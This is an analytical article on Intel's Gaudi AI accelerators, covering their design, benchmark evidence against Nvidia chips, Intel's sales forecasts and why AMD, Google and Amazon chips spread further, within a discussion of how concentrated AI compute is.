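# Intel Gaudi as an alternative to Nvidia in debates over AI compute concentration

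## What is Gaudi, and in what sense is AI compute concentrated?

Gaudi is a line of AI accelerators, data-centre chips designed mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up, developed the first one, and Intel bought the company in 2019. Two more generations followed, in 2022 and 2024. Intel offered them as a substitute for chips from Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity, but few customers bought them. Gaudi comes up in arguments about compute concentration because it seemed for a time to offer a way to reduce it. If a handful of companies control the hardware that AI runs on, another seller should weaken that control.

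That hardware does two kinds of work. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. In inference, the finished model produces outputs for its users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that training is the most computationally intensive step in developing a model, but that inference for all users together generally takes many times as much computation. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, which multiplies one large grid of numbers by another. Most of the small multiplications involved do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do many at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games, suit this work well.

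An accelerator also needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip and must be tuned to its memory and arithmetic units. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, comes with a large stock of ready-made software, and developers wrote most AI programs for it first. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites the analyst Su Lian Jye as saying that CUDA is appealing because nobody has to code complex functions from scratch. But a company's code then depends on Nvidia's hardware, and moving it to a rival chip is a nuisance even if the rival is cheaper or faster.

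### How Gaudi works

Gaudi divides a model's arithmetic between two kinds of circuit. A matrix engine does the large matrix multiplications, and programmable tensor cores, eight of them in the first generation, do the rest. Developers write kernels for these cores in a variant of C. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and In-depth Performance Study of Large Language Models*, traced where each operation ran on a first-generation chip. They found that only matrix products ran on the matrix engine, and that even multiplying a matrix by a single number was done on the tensor cores.

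When both circuits multiplied matrices in batches of 64, with matrices at least 512 numbers wide, the matrix engine managed a little over 14 trillion operations a second and the tensor cores a little over 2 trillion, a gap of nearly seven to one. This gap is harmless when the tensor cores have little work, but the matrix engine has to wait for them when they have a lot.

Language models produce this situation. Nearly all of them use the transformer design, in which the model compares every token (roughly, every word) of a text with every other. A text of N tokens yields an N × N grid of scores. A function called softmax then turns each row of the grid into weights that add up to one, replacing each score xᵢ with exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). Computing the scores is a matrix multiplication, but softmax isn't, so it has to run on the slower tensor cores. At 2,048 tokens, the length in the test, they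 must process about 4.2 million scores per grid. Zhang and colleagues found that softmax took up more than 80% of the tensor cores' running time in a single transformer layer, and that the matrix engine sat idle for long stretches.

Clever programming can recover some of this loss. *GFormer* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits the comparison step in two. One part looks only at a window of nearby tokens, using a kernel hand-written for the tensor cores, and the other uses an approximation that avoids softmax and runs mostly on the matrix engine. This ran up to twice as fast on a language model and up to 2.2 times as fast on an image model. But it changes the model's mathematics as well as its code, which is more than a developer with a working Nvidia program would expect to do. Both studies concern the first generation of Gaudi, and their exact ratios may not hold for later ones.

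High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast stacked memory beside the processor that keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data. The first Gaudi had 32 gigabytes of it.

Gaudi's networking was more unusual, because Habana put ports for Ethernet, the usual data-centre networking standard, on the chip itself. Large models need many linked accelerators, and Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own NVLink inside a server and often with InfiniBand equipment between servers. ServeTheHome, in *Rumor on the Street Intel Gaudi2 Getting an AI Accelerator Super Cluster* (2023), described the first Gaudi as in some ways ahead of its time, partly because Ethernet helped it fit into the biggest data-centre operators' existing networks.

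| Generation | Launch | Manufacturing process | HBM | Ethernet ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudi | 2019 | TSMC, 16 nm | 32 GB | 10 × 100 gigabits/s |
| Gaudi 2 | 2022 | TSMC, 7 nm | 96 GB | 24 × 100 gigabits/s |
| Gaudi 3 | 2024 | TSMC, 5 nm | 128 GB | 24 × 200 gigabits/s |

Intel rates Gaudi 3's peak speed at up to twice Gaudi 2's in 8-bit arithmetic and up to four times in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. It also advertises 33% more connectivity than Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, based on 1,200 gigabytes a second for Gaudi 3 and Nvidia's specification of 900 for the H100. This comparison somewhat overstates Gaudi's advantage, because Gaudi's figure covers traffic both inside a server and between servers. The H100's figure covers only NVLink, and an H100 system has additional network cards for traffic that leaves the server.

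### Four layers of concentration

Intel owns chip factories, but TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (contract chip manufacturer), made all three generations of Gaudi. TSMC also makes Nvidia's accelerators, so a customer who switched from Nvidia to Gaudi would still have depended on the same manufacturer. Gaudi was an alternative only in chip design, which is one of at least four things "compute concentration" can refer to. The others are who manufactures the chips, who makes their memory, and who owns them once they are running.

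Manufacturing is the most concentrated of the four. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the foundry market for processes of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung held the rest, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of each step in the AI supply chain, also puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working accelerator, at roughly 90%. Taiwan accounts for 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the entire HBM market, and the largest of the three has about 57% of it.

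A new chip designer does not relieve either of these bottlenecks, and its orders join the same queues. The distinction also matters for policy, because Sastry and colleagues list the concentrated supply chain as one of the properties that make computing hardware a practical means of governing AI.

### What Nvidia's share is a share of

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the design layer range from about 60% to over 90%. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts as the total. The lowest figure in the table below is an estimate from *AI Chip Sales*, a public database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

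| Source | Nvidia's share | What is counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | over 90% | data-centre GPUs | 2024 paper, using sources from 2021 and 2023 |
| Akimitsu | about 86% | AI accelerators, revenue or units unspecified | 2025 |
| Koh | around 80% | high-end data-centre AI chips, industry estimates | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 65% | cumulative computing capacity sold | end of 2025 |

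A count of GPUs leaves out Gaudi and two of Nvidia's largest rivals, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because all three are AI accelerators but not GPUs. This makes Nvidia look more dominant. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) put Nvidia's share in February 2026 at more than 90% of data-centre GPUs and over 80% of AI accelerators.

Epoch AI's figure measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, therefore count as 2.3 million. Google comes second, with 18%. Through 2025 Google was the only direct buyer of its own TPUs, so a tally of chips sold on the open market would miss them. Excluding Google's 18% from Epoch AI's total raises Nvidia's share from 65% to 79% (65/82), very near the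 industry estimates that Koh reports. The match may be a coincidence, since those estimates come without a method, but the calculation shows how much the choice of denominator can change Nvidia's share.

Epoch AI's estimate has weaknesses. It relies on chips' peak speed on paper, which is a rough guide to real performance. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, which tilts a cumulative total slightly towards Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the six designers in the dataset as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Intel is not among them, so the total excludes Gaudi.

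The 90%, 86% and 65% figures use different units, so together they don't show that Nvidia was collapsing. A better test is to compare shares measured in the same unit. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same as its share of everything sold up to then. A year later, Hindustan Times, in *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power, which may reflect a modest decline or a different way of counting.

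Economists usually condense such shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. On Epoch AI's shares, Nvidia and Google alone contribute

65² + 18² = 4,225 + 324 = 4,549.

The other 17% adds about 100 to the index if three firms split it evenly and 289 if one firm holds all of it, so the index for accelerator design is about 4,600 to 4,800. Voronoi lists quarterly shipments for every firm in the total, and those figures give about 4,800.

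Akimitsu notes that US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, a line they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. Accelerator design is at more than two and a half times that level, equivalent to a market of about two equal firms. Design would stay above the line with a different denominator, since Nvidia's share alone adds 7,396 to the index at 86% and 3,600 even at 60%. In Akimitsu's tables, HBM scores 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100, so by this measure memory is about as concentrated as design, and packaging is much more concentrated. A high index does not by itself prove that a firm can dictate prices or terms, because that depends on how easily buyers can switch, which CUDA affects.

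### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that operate data centres on the largest scale, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all but Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out part of their capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world total, or the equivalent of some 5 million H100s, of which TPUs account for nearly 4 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

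Ownership is far less concentrated than design, because five firms share the 71%, while Nvidia alone accounts for 65% of design. If the four hyperscalers other than Google divide their 46 points evenly, the HHI for ownership is about 1,150, plus a little for smaller owners. A lopsided split in which none of the four exceeds Google raises it to about 1,700.

Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud companies' own. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million operating worldwide. Ownership figures are therefore a much better guide to who can grant or refuse access to chips than to who is training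 models on them.

Concentration can also fall in one layer while rising in another. When Google installs its own TPUs, it reduces Nvidia's share of chip design but increases its own share of compute ownership. An accelerator sold on the open market, as Gaudi was, could in principle have reduced Nvidia's share without increasing the five largest owners' share of compute, provided that other buyers wanted it.

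## Could Gaudi have relieved the Nvidia shortage of 2023 and 2024?

Many buyers in 2023 wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could deliver. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million in the third quarter alone, and that customers still had to wait 36 to 52 weeks for a server containing H100s. The sales estimate covers both the H100 and the older A100, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* mentions only the H100. By Omdia's estimate, Meta and Microsoft each bought up to 150,000 H100s, three times as many as Google, Amazon, Oracle or Tencent. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo, which sell to ordinary businesses, could not get enough to fill their orders.

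Even the largest companies ran short. In *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) noted that Microsoft was reportedly rationing hardware among its own teams. Microsoft had also listed GPU availability as a risk in its annual filing.

By early 2024, the bank UBS estimated the wait for an H100 at three to four months, down from eight to eleven. Tom's Hardware suggested two possible reasons: TSMC may have expanded its advanced packaging faster than expected, or US export rules may have freed chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold in China. Gaudi's best opportunity was therefore in 2023, when Intel was selling Gaudi 2. Gaudi 3 did not reach the market until the autumn of 2024.

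### Who proposed Gaudi as the remedy?

The claim that Gaudi could relieve the shortage came mostly from Intel. In September 2023 its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told financial analysts that the difficulty of getting GPUs had "more customers taking a look at Gaudi as an alternative", and that Gaudi's prices were more attractive, according to Fudzilla's *Intel benefits from Nvidia AI chip shortage* (2023). Two months later Ogi Brkic, an Intel manager, presented a slide that called Gaudi 2 the "only viable alternative to H100" and spoke of "huge demand for Gaudi right now", as Fierce Sensors' *Intel calls its Gaudi2 the 'only viable alternative' to Nvidia’s H100* reported.

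By March 2024 Intel was making a different and much narrower claim, that Gaudi was the "only benchmarked alternative". That can be true simply because no other rival submitted results to the benchmark, however good their chips were.

Some of the trade press took up the argument. Zuhair, in *Intel Gaudi2 Accelerator MLPerf Benchmarks Show A Viable AI Alternative*, called Gaudi 2 a strong alternative given the H100 shortage, but added that Intel still had work to do. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, expected both Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI300 to launch with technically better hardware than the H100, but this forecast did not cover how many chips Intel could deliver. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Gaudi* page carried a headline about an Nvidia customer switching to Intel because of the shortage and rising prices, but the customer, the South Korean internet company Naver, had moved to Intel's ordinary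 processors, not to Gaudi.

The best-known early user was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It was the first to use a supercomputer that Intel had built from Gaudi 2 chips, and ABI Research's *Is NVIDIA's AI Dominance in High-Performance Computing Being Challenged?* listed it among the companies that had turned to other suppliers. Intel also invested $50 million in Stability AI, according to a footnote in the *AI Foundation Models technical update report* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, so its choice of Gaudi is weak evidence of what a buyer without that link would have done. In June 2024 Intel named three more users: Naver, the public-private alliance AI Sweden, and Seekr, a software company that rented its capacity from Intel's own cloud.

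People studying concentration showed less interest in Gaudi. Vipra and Myers West gave Gaudi 2 one sentence, describing it as supposedly better than the A100 "but not comparable to the H100". They thought AMD might offer an attractive alternative while demand was so high. They also warned that anyone hoping to compete with Nvidia in chip design would have to get manufacturing capacity from TSMC.

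In April 2024 the CMA listed Intel with AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as companies that had released or announced competing chips, and reported that some in the industry expected more competition as a result. It mentioned Gaudi 3 only in footnotes, in the titles of two news articles. France's Autorité de la concurrence (2025), in an opinion dated June 2024, mentions Gaudi 3 when describing Intel's business and counts AMD and Intel as Nvidia's main historical competitors. It was concerned about Nvidia, particularly the industry's dependence on CUDA, according to Silicon UK's *France Prepares Formal Nvidia Antitrust Charges*. Intel argued that Gaudi was a remedy, and reporters repeated the argument, but neither authority singled it out as one, and nor did the AI Now Institute.

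### How close did Gaudi come to the H100?

The most widely quoted evidence comes from MLPerf, a set of timed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organizes. Chip makers run the tests on their own machines under common rules and submit the results for publication, so Intel produced and paid for its own Gaudi scores.

In a 2023 test, each chip had to summarise news articles with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gaudi 2 reached 78% of the H100's speed when the system had all the articles from the start, and 92% when requests arrived one after another and needed prompt answers. It was at least twice as fast as the A100. The gap with the H100 was smaller than Vipra and Myers West's verdict suggests, and a chip that fast would have been well worth having for a company that faced a year's wait. However, GPT-J is small enough to fit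 in the memory of a single accelerator, so the test is weak evidence of how Gaudi handled models that need many chips working together.

For larger models, Intel announced Gaudi's scores without giving the H100's. In March 2024 it reported that Gaudi 2 could produce 8,035 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, or 6,287.5 when requests came in one by one. In June 2024 it reported that 1,024 Gaudi 2s completed MLPerf's GPT-3 training test in 66.9 minutes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but the test covers only 1% of its training. The result showed that a thousand Gaudis could train a large model together for an hour. Real training runs last weeks, so a developer also needs to know how often the chips fail and how quickly the work resumes.

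Intel's third result, also from June 2024, was for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a trained model for a particular use. Eight Gaudi 2s took 78.1 minutes to fine-tune Llama 2 70B. Intel disclosed that engineers from its own Habana Labs and from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had led the task force responsible for the test's rules and reference code. Intel's engineers therefore knew the test unusually well, although this does not invalidate the time.

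Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that nobody had independently verified Intel's claims that Habana's chips beat Nvidia's. According to a 2023 headline in Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face had found that Gaudi outran the H100 on models that combine images and text, but Hugging Face worked with Habana's engineers on that test, as it did on the MLPerf test. In February 2025, Fellows (2025) published a detailed comparison of Gaudi 3 and the H100 in *The New AI Accelerator Economic Landscape*, after testing both chips for Signal65, an analyst firm outside Intel. This comparison was not fully independent either. Intel distributes the paper on its website, the cover has the words "in partnership with", and Signal65 discloses that it advises and consults for companies it mentions. The paper does not specify who paid for the tests.

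Fellows ran two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a small one on a single chip and a 70-billion-parameter one on eight. Gaudi 3 ranged from 15% slower than the H100 to 30% faster. Gaudi did better when the input was short and the output long, as when a model drafts a document from a brief instruction, and the H100 did better when the input was long and the output short. Fellows found that Gaudi did 1.1 to 2.5 times as much work per dollar as the H100.

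These two ranges are inconsistent. At the prices Fellows used, an H100 server cost 1.9 times as much as a Gaudi 3 server. A Gaudi that ran 15% slower would still do about 62% more work per dollar (0.85 × 1.9 ≈ 1.62). The advantage would shrink to 10% only if Gaudi ran at 58% of the H100's speed. Either some of the tests went considerably worse for Gaudi than the summary indicates, or Fellows used different prices for part of the calculation.

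The prices themselves also favoured Gaudi. Fellows took the H100 price from a reseller's quote, $267,494 for eight, but had no such quote for Gaudi. The Gaudi server's price is Intel's list price of $125,000 for eight chips plus the cost of the rest of the H100 machine. Intel itself had estimated that $125,000 was about two-thirds of what a comparable platform cost, which implies roughly $187,500 for the competitor. This makes a large difference in the one case for which Fellows prints the full sum, an 8-bit test with short inputs and outputs:

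| | H100 | Gaudi 3 | Gaudi's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 26,933 | 23,099 | |
| Server price used by Fellows | $300,107 | $157,613 | 63% |
| Server price using Intel's estimate for the competitor | about $220,100 | $157,613 | 20% |

Gaudi still comes out ahead, but an advantage of 20% is much easier to lose to the cost of rewriting software.

A second set of tests used chips that anyone could rent, so it avoids the problem of quoted prices. In March 2025 Signal65 compared servers on IBM Cloud, where eight Gaudi 3s cost $60 an hour and eight H100s cost $85. IBM charged the same $85 for eight H200s, an improved H100 with more memory, so a customer choosing on performance would have compared Gaudi with the H200. Signal65's *Intel Gaudi 3 Accelerates AI at Scale on IBM Cloud* reports that Gaudi was 8.5% to 21% faster than the H200 on Mixtral, a mid-sized model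 from the French company Mistral. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, Gaudi came within 10% of the H200 and was more than twice as fast as the H100.

Signal65's cost figures also need some care. On Granite, a small IBM model, it put Gaudi's speed between the H100's and the H200's, yet credited Gaudi with 60% more output per dollar than the H200. If Gaudi is slower than the H200 and rents for $60 against $85, it can deliver at most 42% more per dollar (85/60 ≈ 1.42). Signal65 called the results a preview and acknowledged that they covered only a small part of the possible settings. It did not say who had paid for them.

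Both Signal65 studies tested only inference, so neither supports a claim about training. Gaudi 3 was roughly as fast as the chip that had been scarce in 2023, but Nvidia was already replacing that chip when Signal65 published its comparisons. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, to late 2024, and estimates that Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's sales by the middle of 2025.

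### How many chips could Intel have supplied?

In July 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told analysts that Intel had a "pipeline of opportunities" for AI chips worth more than $1 billion through 2024, most of it for Gaudi. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, later explained that the pipeline counted "any customer that we could potentially see some business from" who had expressed some interest, so it did not represent orders. In January 2024 Intel raised the figure to more than $2 billion. In April Gelsinger forecast sales of just over $500 million for the year, but he withdrew the forecast in October. Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* sets out this sequence.

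Doubts within Intel about its AI chip sales predated the $500 million forecast. Three people familiar with Intel's internal forecast told Reuters, for an October 2024 investigation, that its teams had expected to sell at most $500 million of AI chips even before the July 2023 announcement. One of them said that Gelsinger rejected the number and insisted that Intel give investors a figure of at least $1 billion. Two sources said that Intel then reached that target partly by counting chips unrelated to Gaudi. Calcalist's *Pat Gelsinger’s Intel vision* has the full account.

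Two sources also said that when Gelsinger announced the $1 billion, Intel had not secured anything near the TSMC capacity it would need to sell that much. If they were right, Intel could not have met that demand even if every interested customer had ordered. Intel did not address capacity in the reply that Reuters printed. It said that Gelsinger had accurately described prospective deals, that no company turns its whole pipeline into revenue, and that it made no apology for ambitious targets. The sources are anonymous, but Zinsner's on-the-record definition of the pipeline supports the first part of their account.

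Dividing these sums by Intel's list prices gives the number of chips they could buy. In June 2024, Intel priced a kit of eight Gaudi 2s with their circuit board at $65,000 and a kit of eight Gaudi 3s at $125,000, or $8,125 and $15,625 a chip. It published these prices "for modeling purposes only", and large buyers may have paid less. The last column below divides each sum by the $102.3 billion that Nvidia earned from AI computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI, which took the figure from Nvidia's accounts.

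| Intel's figure | Gaudi 2 chips it would buy | Gaudi 3 chips it would buy | Share of Nvidia's compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion pipeline (July 2023) | 123,000 | 64,000 | 1.0% |
| $2 billion pipeline (January 2024) | 246,000 | 128,000 | 2.0% |
| $500 million forecast (April 2024) | 61,500 | 32,000 | 0.5% |

If Intel had met its forecast, it would have sold between 32,000 and 61,500 chips in a year. Nvidia sold nearly half a million in a single quarter of 2023, and Meta alone bought up to 150,000. Revenue somewhat understates Gaudi's contribution because the chips were cheap. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 sold for about $28,200 on average in 2024. If all of Nvidia's revenue had come from chips at that price, Intel's forecast would have equalled 0.9% of Nvidia's volume if Intel sold only Gaudi 3s, or 1.7% if it sold only the slower Gaudi 2s. Even the full $2 billion,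 which nobody at Intel described as expected sales, would have added only a few per cent.

A supply that small could still have helped some buyers. Zinsner said that Intel was aiming Gaudi at customers who wanted to build AI systems on their own premises rather than in the cloud. These were the companies that Dell, HPE and Lenovo were struggling to serve. $500 million would have paid for the chips in 4,000 to 7,700 eight-chip servers. One server might have been enough for a hospital or a bank at the back of Nvidia's queue, but Gaudi would not have visibly shortened the wait for everyone else.

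To make more Gaudi chips, Intel would have needed suppliers that other chipmakers also relied on. Gaudi 2 used an older 7-nanometre process, so it did not compete with the H100 for wafers, but it depended on the same memory and packaging suppliers. Gaudi 3 used a 5-nanometre process, whose production lines were more heavily used. In October 2024, the Taiwanese newspaper *Economic Daily News* reported that Intel was reducing its Gaudi 3 orders, and the newspaper's industry sources expected other TSMC customers to take up the capacity quickly. To the extent that they were right, each additional Gaudi 3 would have displaced some other chip, and the total supply would have risen little.

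TrendForce's *Intel May Cut Gaudi 3's 2025 Shipment Target by 30%* (2024) summarises a report that Intel lowered its 2025 target from 300,000–350,000 chips to 200,000–250,000. Intel declined to comment. Even the lower target looks implausibly high, because at list price those chips would have brought in $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion, at least six times the sales forecast that Gelsinger abandoned the same month.

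By then Intel was having trouble selling its chips, and supply was no longer the difficulty. According to Reuters' sources, Gelsinger had told large customers, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, that Intel could offer alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. When the customers asked for details, Intel's managers had little to show, and some of the deals fell through. Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* reports that on the October earnings call Gelsinger attributed the slow sales to customers being caught between Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and to software that was not easy enough to use.

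## Why did AMD, Google and Amazon chips spread further than Gaudi?

AMD sold more than $5 billion of Instinct GPUs in 2024, about ten times the Gaudi sales target that Intel missed that year. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, also installed far more of their chips than Intel sold Gaudi chips. Most of the figures in the table below come from Epoch AI, whose sales data do not cover Gaudi. Epoch AI thinks all the designers it leaves out, including Intel, Meta and Microsoft, together probably have less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

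| | Gaudi 3 | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Intel (Habana Labs) | AMD | Google, with Broadcom | Amazon (Annapurna Labs), with Marvell and Alchip |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Main buyers | businesses, through Dell and IBM Cloud | cloud companies such as Microsoft; US government supercomputing | Google, which rents some to customers such as Anthropic | Amazon, which rents most to Anthropic |
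| Programming | PyTorch, with TPC-C for custom kernels | PyTorch, with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA | JAX or PyTorch, through Google's XLA compiler | PyTorch or JAX, through Amazon's Neuron software |
| Latest figures | no sales figure; $361 million of stock written off in mid-2025 | over $5 billion in 2024; roughly $4–5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 | about $12 billion spent in 2025 | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 |

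The sums are not quite comparable, because AMD's includes its profit, while Google's is what it paid Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 1.4 million of them would have cost about $5.6 billion.

### Google and Amazon did not have to find buyers

Google knows who will use a new TPU before it orders the chip. *Debunking the CUDA Myth Towards GPU-based AI Systems* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) observes that few companies besides hyperscalers have succeeded with specialised AI chips, because hyperscalers can spread the development cost over millions of customers. Amazon also had one very large customer, Anthropic. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips, and it estimates that two data-centre sites built for Anthropic held about a million of them at the end of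 2025. Amazon could therefore concentrate on making its software work for one company's models, while Intel had to support whatever its scattered customers wanted to run.

Amazon also avoids paying another chip designer's profit margin. A Trainium2 costs Amazon $4,000 and has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, which works out to roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent. Gaudi 3, which is about as fast as an H100 on paper, had a list price of $15,625. The $4,000 probably leaves out much of Amazon's spending on design, but Intel would still have had to offer a very large discount to interest Amazon in Gaudi.

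An assured buyer does not guarantee success. Microsoft has plenty of internal demand, but there is little public evidence that its Maia chip has approached the scale of the TPU. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but Epoch AI believes that most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Large AI companies are still trying to develop chips for their own use. OpenAI has developed one with Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

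AMD is a better comparison for Intel, because it also had to persuade other companies to buy its chips. It had one large government order, for the American supercomputer El Capitan. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the 44,500 chips in that machine cost $267 million to $334 million, more than half of Intel's 2024 sales target for Gaudi. But the order was about 6% of AMD's Instinct revenue for the year, so most of that revenue must have come from other orders.

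One reason was probably the hardware. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, when H100s were still scarce, while Gaudi 3 arrived the following autumn. The MI300X had 192 gigabytes of memory and could read 5.3 terabytes a second. Gaudi 3 had 128 gigabytes and 3.7 terabytes a second, because Intel used an older type of HBM, as *Intel Gaudi's third and final hurrah is an AI accelerator* (2024) points out. Memory speed matters a great deal in inference because a chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each new token, so its arithmetic units are often idle until the data arrives, as Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

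AMD's chip was also cheap for large customers. Epoch AI cites a report that Microsoft paid around $10,000 for each MI300X. Gaudi 3's list price was lower than the price of Nvidia's chips but higher than what AMD charged its biggest customers, though Intel may have given discounts too.

### How much did software hold Gaudi back?

Intel partly blamed "software ease of use" for Gaudi's slow sales, although it had promised customers in a September 2024 brochure that they could move their models to Gaudi with "as few as 3-5 lines of code" (Intel, 2024). That may be enough to make a model run, because most developers write in PyTorch, a framework that passes each operation to the installed chip's software, but making the model run fast is much harder.

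Inflection AI worked with Intel to move its inference software from Nvidia's chips to Gaudi, and described "a myriad of hard challenges". Garg (2025) notes in *Porting Inflection AI’s Inference Stack to Intel Gaudi* that PyTorch has grown to more than 2,000 operations in ten years. A rival chip needs a fast version of every operation that a customer's model uses.

Lee and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST, Naver Cloud and the start-up SqueezeBits, measured the problem by comparing Gaudi 2 with Nvidia's A100. TSMC makes both chips on the same 7-nanometre process, and both use the same type of memory. Intel had named Naver as a Gaudi user, so the team had some stake in the results, but it was frank about the faults it found.

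Gaudi 2's matrix engine reached 99.3% of its advertised speed on large matrices, and the chip beat the A100 on every matrix shape tested. But Intel's software offset much of this advantage. Recommendation systems, which choose what to show a user, spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables, and Intel's lookup routine ran at 37% of the speed of the GPU version.

The language-model software was worse. A model generating text stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, so that it need not compute them again. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, keeps this store in small blocks scattered through memory. Intel's version of vLLM had two faults:

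- It padded the list of blocks for short requests with zeros until it was as long as the list for the longest request. The chip then fetched blocks that it did not need.
- It collected all the blocks in one place before starting to multiply, so the matrix engine had to wait for the tensor cores.

A rewritten version fetches only the necessary blocks and divides the work into slices so that the two kinds of circuit can work at the same time. This made the routine 7.4 times as fast even when there was no padding to remove. It rose from about 6% of the A100's speed, the figure Lee and colleagues give for Intel's original software, to 45%. With the faster routine, Gaudi 2 ran the whole task at 101% of the A100's speed because its matrix engine made up for the remaining weakness. The recommendation system reached 80% of the A100's speed after similar work.

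Part of that last gap comes from the hardware. Gaudi 2 reads at least 256 bytes of memory at a time and wastes the rest when it needs less. The improved lookup routine reached 95% of the A100's throughput on entries of 256 bytes or more, but only 47% on smaller ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's strength comes more from its large stock of ready-made software than from CUDA itself. Their results support this for inference, although they did not test training and the A100 was already an old chip. They also found that programmers could write kernels for Gaudi's tensor cores but could not use those kernels to control the matrix engine, as they can with the equivalent circuits on an Nvidia chip. Programmers had to rely on Intel's compiler, which they could not inspect or adjust, so outsiders could fix only some of Gaudi's problems without waiting for Intel.

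Gaudi 3 also had room for improvement. Sail, which sells inference, raised its use of the chip's memory bandwidth from 37% to 59% when running one of Google's open models, and so produced 60% more tokens.

But Gaudi's rivals had software problems too. Lee and colleagues say that Google and Amazon gave outside programmers less low-level access to their chips than Intel did. SemiAnalysis measured AMD's MI300X at about 620 teraflops (trillion operations a second), 47% of the advertised 1,307. The tests were different, but Gaudi 2 came much closer to its advertised speed on plain matrix multiplication than the MI300X, which outsold Gaudi.

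AMD's newer chips have also needed a lot of tuning. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) tracks one Chinese model on AMD's MI355X from February to May 2026. At a fixed response speed for each user, output per chip rose 19-fold, from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second. The baseline was only four days after the model's release, so the improvement looks larger than it would from a later one. Peak output rose about fivefold. Much of the gain came from new kernels in AMD's own library.

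Bad software hurt Gaudi more than AMD largely because Gaudi's customers were smaller. Adapting a program costs about the same however many chips will run it. If the work costs $5 million, a buyer of 100,000 chips spends $50 a chip, while a company with eight servers, or 64 chips, spends about $78,000 a chip. Meta could afford to adapt its training to AMD's chips, as it described in a 2026 paper, but most of the businesses that Intel hoped would install Gaudi on their own premises could not afford such work.

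### Would there be another Gaudi?

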